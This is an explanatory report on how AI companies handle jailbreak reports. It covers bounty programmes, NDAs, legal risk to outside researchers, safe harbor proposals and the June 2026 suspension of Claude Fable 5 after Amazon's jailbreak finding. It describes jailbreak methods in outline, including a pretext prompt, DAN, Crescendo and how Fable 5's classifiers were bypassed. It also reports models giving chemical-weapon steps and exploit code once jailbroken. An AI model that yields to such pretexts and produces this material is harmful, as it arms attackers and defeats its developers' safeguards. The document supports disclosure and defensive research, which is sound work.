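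OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from both of these bounties but accepts some through a third, which concerns biological weapons. Under its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer five forbidden questions in a fresh chat without triggering the moderation system. It could award smaller sums for partial success at its discretion. The contest covered only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, not in ChatGPT. In July, OpenAI (2026) replaced this temporary contest with a permanent private programme, doubled the reward and extended the programme to GPT-5.6. Researchers still have to apply, and those OpenAI accepts sign an NDA.

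Anthropic also has a closed programme for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has a separate, more open one for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks.

| Programme | What it accepts | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Software flaws, not jailbreaks | Up to $100,000 before bonuses | With OpenAI's permission |
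| OpenAI, safety | Prompt injection, leaked company secrets and account abuse, not jailbreaks | Up to $7,500 | No terms in the launch announcement |
| OpenAI, biology | Jailbreaks that work on a whole set of questions | Up to $50,000 | NDA |
| Anthropic, weapons | Jailbreaks for weapons of mass destruction | Bounty | NDA, which still applies after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for cyberattacks | None | Allowed once both sides agree on timing |
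| Google, AI | Model extraction and most prompt attacks, not jailbreaks | Bounty, such as $1,337 for Comment and Control | Allowed |
| Microsoft, AI | Adversarial examples and model extraction, among others | Bounty, such as $8,000 for Zenity's attack on Copilot Studio | Asked LayerX to wait 90 days |

Longpre and colleagues found that Google recognises four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three of them, sending complaints about content elsewhere. Microsoft has revised its AI policy more often than any other company in Piao and colleagues' sample, mainly to change how it judges and pays for reports. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) limit their programmes to conventional problems, such as stolen company data and access to other people's accounts. SpaceXAI asks researchers to email anything about the model's behaviour to a safety address.

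### Permission to publish

OpenAI's terms for ordinary security flaws give the company more control over publication than coordinated disclosure usually does. Its rules on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, posted when the top reward was still $20,000, require researchers to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises release. The team aims to do this within 90 days, but the rules don't let researchers publish if it takes longer.

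In a later policy, OpenAI (2025) asks researchers to keep quiet while it works on a fix and then to agree on a timetable with it. This can work when a company answers promptly, as OpenAI did when Dropbox got around its filter. But in a case like Mindgard's, where Cursor still hadn't fixed the bug after seven months, a researcher bound by OpenAI's rules would have to stay silent or break them.

The same policy limits what customers can learn from official records. OpenAI generally assigns CVEs only to flaws in software that people install, not to flaws on its own servers, and never to jailbreaks. It also assigns them only to flaws found outside its normal internal checks.

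The NDAs for jailbreaks are much stricter. Under OpenAI's rules for the GPT-5.5 contest, the NDA covered "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Participants in Anthropic's programme on weapons-related jailbreaks may not disclose any jailbreak without the company's express consent, even after the company has fixed it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that terms like these keep information from people who need it. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on several others, but it isn't clear that a researcher who has signed an NDA is allowed to warn the other companies. The researcher also can't freely tell a government. The public doesn't learn how many serious jailbreaks people have found or how long the companies took to block them.

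Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Some researchers seem to agree. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 contest, most commenters on the technology forum Hacker News were critical, and one wrote that the work suited their interests but that the NDA was a lot to ask. These comments don't show how many qualified people chose not to enter.

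Governments have begun to discourage such agreements for software in general. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four allied agencies advised software companies to avoid blanket NDAs and silent fixes. *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the agencies also recommended the widest possible scope for testing, a reply within two or three working days, and CVEs for flaws that companies find themselves. OpenAI aims to send a first reply within three working days, in line with this advice, but its CVE policy is narrower than the agencies recommend.

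In May, a researcher at the security firm GitGuardian found some of CISA's cloud keys in a public code repository. Nobody answered the nine emails he sent, and the agency first heard of the problem from a reporter.

### Reports with nowhere to go

A researcher who doesn't get into the closed programmes, or won't sign the NDA, has few ways to report a dangerous jailbreak. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI's safety address with details of a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request. He included partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

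Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the reporting tools inside Google's product. Users can click a thumbs-down button and label an answer unsafe, or fill in a form to explain why it breaks the law in their country. Both tools deal with one answer at a time, so neither has a place to explain a method that produces thousands of such answers. Users get no acknowledgement after clicking the thumbs-down button, and the legal form states that Google may take no action.

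The two authors suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some companies' silence, because a record showing that a company knew about a danger could later help someone sue it for negligence. They note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited AI companies' liability for mass harm, but later backed away from it. The testimony is evidence that OpenAI worries about liability, but it is weak evidence about why SpaceXAI didn't answer an email, which a technical failure like the one at Cursor could also explain.

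Barton-Cooper and Gleave's other main complaint is that companies grade the jailbreaks themselves, usually against criteria the researcher can't see. Developers advertise how well their models resist attack, so they have a reason to call a finding minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't describe a jailbreak that a company graded too low. But a researcher who has signed an NDA couldn't publish the evidence for such a complaint, and nobody outside the company reviews an appeal against the grade.

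Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this argument. Gleave's organisation tests models for the developers, and Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks that a better-funded system might pay for. However, readers can check their description of the NDAs against the wording OpenAI published.

### Why companies keep jailbreaks out

Google and OpenAI both argue that jailbreaks don't suit a bounty. Google says that jailbreaks need long-term work, that each one affects only the session of the person who uses it, and that preventing them completely may be infeasible. OpenAI says on Bugcrowd that model safety problems differ from individual bugs that an engineer can fix directly. It asks people to report them through a feedback form instead, so that its researchers can use the reports to improve the model.

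Most jailbreaks affect only the user's own session. Someone who tricks a chatbot into swearing, for example, harms nobody else. But a jailbreak that helps someone make a chemical weapon can harm other people. OpenAI's biology bounty reflects this distinction by paying for dangerous jailbreaks and excluding trivial ones.

The argument about long-term work is a weak reason to refuse reports, because a developer that studies the problem for years will still need examples. It is a better reason not to promise payment for every report. If a model has hundreds of working jailbreaks, a company could keep paying for them indefinitely without making the model much safer.

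Companies also have to deal with a large number of reports. OpenAI's Bugcrowd page puts its list of excluded jailbreaks between two warnings in capital letters to stop and read, which suggests that many people had been submitting them anyway. AI has made the problem worse for everyone who runs a bounty. Clubic reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a rise in unreliable reports, many of them written with AI. Applications, proof requirements and OpenAI's bonus for reproducible demonstrations help companies find useful reports, but they also shut out capable people with no reputation.

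The best argument for secrecy is that the findings can be dangerous. If a researcher posted an unpatched jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons, an attacker could use it that day. Publishing the model's answers may be worse, because working instructions for a weapon stay dangerous after the company blocks the jailbreak. The jailbreak may also still work on a competitor's model.

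These dangers justify keeping the answers secret permanently and the exact prompt secret for a long time, but not a permanent ban on saying that a jailbreak existed, roughly what it could do and how long the company took to block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that would let researchers publish a general account after a fix or a set period, and tell governments and other affected companies before then.

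Secrecy also has risks. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone who finds a jailbreak may sell it on the black market. Other researchers post their jailbreaks on X, and many of them refuse to sign NDAs, so an NDA does not keep those prompts out of circulation.

### A shared clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading criteria, keep their programmes open all year and let an independent expert hear appeals. For the longer term, they propose a clearing house, an independent organisation that would handle jailbreak reports for the whole industry. A researcher would prove their identity and submit the jailbreak once, and outside specialists would help judge how dangerous it was. The clearing house would then tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the companies a limited time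 to respond. After that, the researcher could publish and would receive a bounty from a fund the companies paid into. The clearing house would also publish figures for each model, including how long fixes took.

CERT/CC already does much the same for ordinary software, so the idea is plausible, but jailbreaks would be harder to handle. An organisation that held working jailbreaks for every leading model would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. It would also have to judge companies fairly while taking their money. If four companies shared a weakness, the slowest could delay everyone unless the deadline applied regardless. Ordinary software has this last problem too, but a software maker can usually say when a patch is finished, whereas an AI company may block one wording of a jailbreak without knowing whether others still work.

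In March 2025, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* presented a paper by 34 authors that called for a standard report form, bounties for AI flaws and a central body to coordinate disclosure. Several of those authors released a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, on 1 July 2026.

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets dangerous advice from both ChatGPT and Claude. On FLARE-AI's form, the researcher first states whether the flaw has already hurt someone, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves sexual abuse of children. If it does involve such abuse, the tool directs the researcher to the authorities, because possessing child sexual abuse material, even as evidence, can be a crime. Otherwise the researcher fills in between six and 30 fields, depending on how much detail they want to give. The tool then produces a report in a format that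 other organisations' software can read and suggests recipients, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and CERT/CC. The researcher chooses who receives the report and can keep a copy. FLARE-AI stores nothing centrally, which makes it a less tempting target than the proposed clearing house.

Before this, the researcher would have had to fill out a separate form for each organisation. The 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three let people report anonymously. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

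Reports for CERT/CC go into VINCE, the centre's online system for managing disclosures. CERT/CC staff and an AI security team at the same institute review each report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected companies. CERT/CC can also check whether other companies' products share a flaw reported in one model. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI security team and advised the project, told Carnegie Mellon University that the person reporting the flaw usually isn't checking for this.

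FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it opened. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivered reports to only a few organisations and that they were working to connect the others. Security researchers had tried early versions by filing flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to clearer wording and the addition of missing options. Neither the launch post nor the paper describes a flaw that a company fixed because of FLARE-AI, and Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates to future research. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called it early-stage and said its success depended on whether the companies engaged with it.

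CISA also used VINCE for its own reports until 17 September, when it moved to a new platform called VINCE-NT, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026). Anyone reporting a flaw to CISA must now use VINCE-NT, so FLARE-AI's connection to VINCE is no longer enough to reach the agency.

FLARE-AI also can't release a researcher from an NDA. The tool makes it easy to warn several companies at once, but someone who has submitted a jailbreak to OpenAI's biology programme might breach their NDA by using FLARE-AI to send it to Anthropic. Researchers with the most dangerous findings may have agreed not to share them this way.

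The American government has set up a clearing house called Gold Eagle. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes it as a voluntary scheme to check and pass on the growing number of flaws that AI models find in ordinary software. Its stated purpose does not include jailbreaks. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts thought the government had promised too much, although the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

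## Legal risk and account bans for outside researchers

A researcher who won't sign an NDA can still test a chatbot from an ordinary account, but the test will probably break the company's terms of service. The company can then close the account, as several AI companies have done to researchers, and in principle it can sue. Documented lawsuits against people who tested an AI model in good faith are very rare, but the law is unclear enough to worry researchers.

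### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from deliberately getting around Claude's safeguards, for example by "jailbreaking or prompt injection", unless Anthropic has authorised it. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* and its agreement with business customers contain nearly the same words.

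Neither ban depends on motive, so someone who gets Claude to explain how to make a bomb breaks the same rule whether they want to build one or to warn Anthropic. OpenAI's consumer terms also forbid automatically extracting output, which would cover a script that prompts ChatGPT thousands of times for memorised text.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover the Claude app but not the API, forbid conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". Read literally, this could prohibit an accurate report of an embarrassing jailbreak. Anthropic's separate policy for security researchers supports their right to publish, so the company may never apply the clause this way.

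Anthropic and OpenAI can both suspend or close an account for a violation. Both allow appeals but generally refuse refunds. Anthropic treats opening a new account after a ban as another violation. Its consumer terms also make users responsible for losses and legal fees that Anthropic incurs because they breached the terms. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and other organisations, which could include a security firm or a university, and only for claims by third parties.

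### Closed accounts

In the best-known case, the artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce recognisable film characters and scenes. Marcus writes in *An artist fights back* that this took Southen almost no effort and that Midjourney retaliated the same day. Southen and Marcus later described the experiments in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly without warning or explanation. The suspensions quickly cost Southen hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. The paper and Southen's earlier article with Marcus aren't independent sources, because Southen is also one of the paper's 23 authors.

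Midjourney might have defended the suspensions by citing its terms, in which it warned anyone who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues describe this as a penalty for research into copyright. The clause is about infringement, not research, but a researcher who generates film scenes to prove that Midjourney can copy them could reasonably fear that it applies.

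Tim Boucher, another Midjourney user, told the Daily Dot that the company permanently deleted his account less than 24 hours after a technology site published his findings about its product. He had gone to the press because Midjourney's only email address was for billing, and the company sent all other questions to a chat server with about 17 million users. Boucher said the technology site had asked Midjourney for comment but got no answer. The timing suggests that Midjourney deleted his account because of the article, but doesn't prove it.

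Longpre and colleagues also know of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, another chatbot company, during public-interest research. They withhold the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't check these cases or hear the companies' side. They add that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

In October 2026 a security researcher who uses the name log4j reported that OpenAI had disabled their ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had been posting about taking control of a 2025 Samsung television to find out what data it collected, and denied using OpenAI's products to find or exploit flaws. By 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed what triggered the ban, according to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản* ("ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can lock accounts"). If the researcher is right, people can lose access to an AI company's tools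 even when they are studying another company's product.

A banned researcher may lose an account that is essential to their other work. In informal discussions, Longpre and colleagues heard that some researchers might choose milder attacks to avoid trouble. Many test open models such as Meta's Llama, partly because no company can lock them out of a model on their own computer. Longpre and colleagues spoke only with people who had gone ahead with safety research, so the discussions can't be used to estimate how many others gave up.

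### When OpenAI called testing a hack

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and submitted examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and claimed that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI alleged that producing the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts, deceptive prompts and a bug it had promised to fix, according to the filing quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024).

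The Times replied that it had simply used OpenAI's products. In a March filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024), it argued that an article's opening words or sentences were enough to bring out the memorised text. Both accounts could be true, since a short prompt may work only after many failed attempts.

OpenAI said the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT to get evidence for its copyright lawsuit against the company. This was part of OpenAI's defence, and it did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). Dropbox had privately sent OpenAI a report about memorised text a month earlier, and OpenAI had accepted it as a vulnerability. OpenAI may have responded differently to the Times more because the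 newspaper was collecting evidence for a lawsuit than because of any difference in technique.

This filing is the only AI example that Longpre and colleagues give of a company making such an accusation in court. Their examples of legal action against researchers come from ordinary software security and social media. Court records may not show every dispute, because OpenAI's consumer terms send most claims to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days. Fear of a lawsuit can also stop research. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X because Elon Musk might sue them.

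### Anti-hacking law

The main American anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists three elements of a typical claim: the defendant accessed a protected computer, did so without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised, and obtained information from it. Penalties include fines and one to 20 years in prison. Companies can also sue under the Act.

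Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a password-cracking tool, but supplies one when the user claims to be teaching a cybersecurity class and asks for an example of a forbidden tool. The user has accessed the company's computer and obtained information, so a hacking claim would depend on whether that access was authorised. The company could argue that its terms never authorised jailbreaks. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), which gives this example, calls it a stretch to treat such a request as hacking, because the user has only asked questions and hasn't faked a password or broken through a restriction in the code. The case against someone who removes the safeguards from a downloadable model is even weaker, since the developer has already released the whole model.

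This reasoning fits jailbreaks better than prompt injection. An attacker who tricks an AI agent into posting a stranger's access keys also just writes text, but obtains someone else's credentials. A court could more easily see that as unauthorised access. Researchers can reduce the risk by attacking only accounts and projects they control, or by getting permission first, as Carlini and colleagues did before extracting parameters from OpenAI's models.

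In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, while avoiding harm and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. This definition easily covers a researcher testing whether an assistant can be used to steal email, but it may not cover one checking whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women, because bias isn't obviously a security flaw.

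Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, made the same point in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI and had still not received any in January 2026. The policy also does not stop companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it without changing the law.

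### Copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Companies can sue over violations. A wilful violation for commercial advantage or private gain can also be a crime, which could worry a security firm or bug bounty hunter more than a university.

It's unclear whether a chatbot's safeguards count as such a measure, since most of them exist to prevent harmful answers rather than to protect copyrighted works. The argument that they do would be stronger for the jailbreak that got Claude to reproduce nearly all of a Harry Potter novel, because the safeguard it bypassed restricted access to a copyrighted book.

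Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions to section 1201. Software security researchers already had an exemption when AI researchers requested one in the round that ended in 2024. The AI researchers wanted to study "trustworthiness", including whether models produce biased, sexually explicit or infringing material. Cohen, Longpre and representatives of copyright owners took part in the April hearing (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4*, 2024). The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the office to extend the security exemption to AI safety.

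In October 2024, the Copyright Office refused to exempt AI security research from section 1201 of the DMCA. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, who headed the office, thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms, not from section 1201. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. Suzy Wilson, also of the office, told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgement on the research itself (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

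Perlmutter was right that an exemption would not have prevented account bans, but it would have removed one possible ground for a lawsuit. The refusal leaves researchers to guess how a court would apply section 1201 to a jailbreak, though it doesn't make AI testing illegal.

For the next round of exemptions, the U.S. Copyright Office took requests for new ones until 24 August 2026 and published its proposed rule on 28 October. AI researchers can't expect an exemption of their own before October 2027, when the exemptions from this round take effect. Those exemptions will run until October 2030.

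### Two promises to researchers

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make researchers two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue over good-faith testing. The company would declare such testing "authorized" under the CFAA, which removes the central part of a hacking claim. It would also give up claims under section 1201, waive any terms of use that forbid the testing, and publicly confirm the researcher's good faith if someone else sued.

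The second promise, a technical safe harbor, would protect researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to punish good-faith testers, offer a transparent appeal, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. In return, researchers would follow coordinated disclosure. If a test exposed private data, they would stop testing and delete the data.

Both promises would cover every kind of output the company prohibits, not just security flaws. Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not be the sole judge of good faith. Otherwise, it could withdraw protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

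More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbor. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* urged policymakers to make it a top priority. The paper repeated the original finding that none of seven leading developers fully protected outside research, even though many prominent AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage it. The recommendations HackerOne cites for extending safe harbor to AI include the 34-author paper from March 2025 that called for standard flaw reports.

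### Who has adopted them

OpenAI widened its safe harbor after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal. It added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but Longpre and colleagues found it unclear what these terms covered. For example, a researcher without a university post can't tell whether jailbreak testing counts as academic. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, allowed deliberate attacks on its API if the researcher disclosed flaws properly, but did not explicitly promise legal protection. At that time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.

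Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in 2026, lets researchers do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. This limit is reasonable for software bugs that one test can demonstrate, but it is poorly suited to jailbreak studies, which need many attempts to measure how often an attack works.

HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for AI research on 20 January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of use and support researchers whom third parties sue. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page, the protection covers research on safety bypasses and unwanted outputs as well as security flaws. The page also advises companies not to decide alone what counts as good faith or to withdraw protection retroactively.

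HackerOne applies its older safe harbor for ordinary software to new programmes by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version. The launch announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but doesn't name any company that has adopted the AI framework. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. HackerOne's framework wouldn't cover OpenAI's bounty programme because it runs on a rival platform, Bugcrowd.

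### What a company can't promise

A company can give up its right to sue, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or make illegal content legal. In some countries, deliberately getting a model to produce certain images is a crime even when done to test the model. Longpre and colleagues think governments may have to protect such testing by law.

HackerOne's framework covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a travel company adopts it and runs its chatbot on OpenAI's model, the travel company can authorise tests of its own software but can't waive OpenAI's terms. Customers whose data a test exposes could also still sue the researcher, although the travel company would have promised to support the researcher.

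A company that promises not to sue researchers can still suspend their accounts. An automated system that detects requests about weapons can suspend a researcher's account before anyone at the company knows why the researcher asked. A successful appeal weeks later may come too late for someone who needs daily access to the model.

### Telling researchers from attackers

Companies worry that criminals would claim to be researchers to get legal protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what people do rather than who they claim to be. Someone who steals data or uses a jailbreak to commit fraud has broken the rules and isn't protected. The company can judge this afterwards, when it knows how the person used the results.

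A company gives up little by promising not to sue people who have behaved well. The case for a similar promise about account bans is weaker. If a user is close to getting working instructions for a biological weapon, the company has to act before it knows the user's intentions, because suing later would not take the instructions back.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance. Each organisation would receive its own API keys, so the company could trace misuse to it, and the organisation would be responsible for the people it approved. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. But a company could choose only a few friendly partners, and an independent researcher might not find one willing to vouch for them. Companies that don't want to share control could review applications themselves,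 with published criteria, deadlines and reasons for each refusal.

Anthropic vets some users through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, which can relax Claude's safeguards for approved work. Anthropic sets the criteria, and the programmes are for people who need Claude's help with sensitive work. Researchers who want to look for ways around Claude's safeguards need separate permission.

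## The jailbreak report that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 a jailbreak report led the US government to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an AI model that was already on sale. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic switched it off for everyone three days after its public release, and it stayed off until 1 July. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

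Someone else had claimed to jailbreak Fable 5 earlier that week. Some later accounts confuse the two findings, but the government acted on Amazon's.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a small group of trusted organisations, could use it. Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards meant to stop users from accessing those abilities.

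The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. When they block something, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. For example, most people who ask for help finding a weak spot in a login page are checking their own page, but an attacker could ask the same thing, so the classifiers may block both. Fable 5 had a wider safety margin than any earlier Claude model.

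Because of this margin, a jailbreak can get past the classifiers without producing anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous ability, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

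### The launch-week claim

Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator said on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. They posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what they said was the model's system prompt. Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The handover to Opus 4.8 may explain how a user could get another model's answers.

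The dispute was partly about what counts as defeating the model's safeguards. Anthropic said that Pliny had only got past the model's refusals, not the separate classifiers. But Anthropic also counts the model's trained refusals among its defences, so Pliny may have beaten one safeguard, though not the most important one. Outsiders couldn't check this, because screenshots don't show which model wrote an answer and only Anthropic can search its usage records.

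People have made similar claims about other companies' models for years. In *Explained*, Kumari cites DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which was aimed at ChatGPT, and Crescendo, which Microsoft described in 2024 as able to get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

Systematic tests show how well a model resists attack in general much better than a single jailbreak does, and Fable 5 did well in them. The bug bounty firm 0DIN found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, although the shutdown cut short its tests of Fable. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each of four models and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or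 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one on Grok cost about $58, while spending more than $14,200 on Fable turned up none. FAR.AI combined techniques that were already public, so a new technique might still work on Fable. It also published its results after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic says the order followed Amazon's report. The White House adviser David Sacks attributed the finding to a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, which fits Amazon but not Pliny, an anonymous jailbreaker. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines* names Pliny's post as the immediate cause of the shutdown, but neither side in the dispute supports this.

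### From a phone call to an export order

The main events after the launch were:

- **11 June:** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions his researchers' finding on a call with White House officials that they had arranged for another purpose. They encourage him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he does so the same day.
- **12 June, 1 p.m. in Washington:** Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company.
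- **12 June, 5:21 p.m.:** Anthropic receives an export-control order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By 10 p.m. both models are offline.
- **14 June:** Security professionals publish an open letter against the order. Senior Anthropic engineers are in Washington for talks, which reach an impasse two days later.
- **26 June:** The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
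- **30 June:** The government lifts the controls.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returns worldwide.

The order required Anthropic to get government approval before making the models available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, so Anthropic would have needed approval even to give access to a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, although the order didn't tell it to withdraw the models.

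Accounts of the first two days rely heavily on unnamed sources and don't fully agree. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy brought up the finding himself. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. In *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, officials told Axios that they had spent hours early on Friday asking Anthropic to pull the model. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had no warning that the government saw a national security threat. Both could be true if the earlier calls were about the jailbreak and nobody called it a national security threat until the ultimatum.

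Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak before Jassy's call, but Kahn (2026) reported that it was unclear when. The model had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent, so Anthropic had far less than the customary 90 days to respond.

### What the Amazon report showed

On the night of the order, Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

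The fullest public description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, who read it at Anthropic's request. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source programs with published CVEs and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one request but complied with another of a kind that defenders make every day. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether a flaw has been fixed.

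Such a script may have to trigger the flaw to show that the repair works, so running it on an unrepaired program can also demonstrate an attack. Moussouris's test scripts and Anthropic's exploit code may therefore be the same thing. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that the White House was alarmed by the model's ability to write a "proof of concept", which can help attackers break in and help defenders understand what to fix.

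The planted flaws were useful because the model couldn't have remembered them from its training data. But testing with known or planted flaws can't show whether Fable 5 would find serious flaws that nobody knew about, which is the ability that makes Mythos dangerous. Stamos said that Fable couldn't find every security bug in the core of the Linux operating system, and that Amazon wasn't claiming it could. According to GeekWire, Andrew Morris of the security firm GreyNoise told The Wall Street Journal that the report showed Fable finding bugs in at least four programs, but that this was still far from dangerous information.

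Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This supports Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and didn't say how many attempts each model needed. The comparison also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show what the jailbreak might have produced on harder code.

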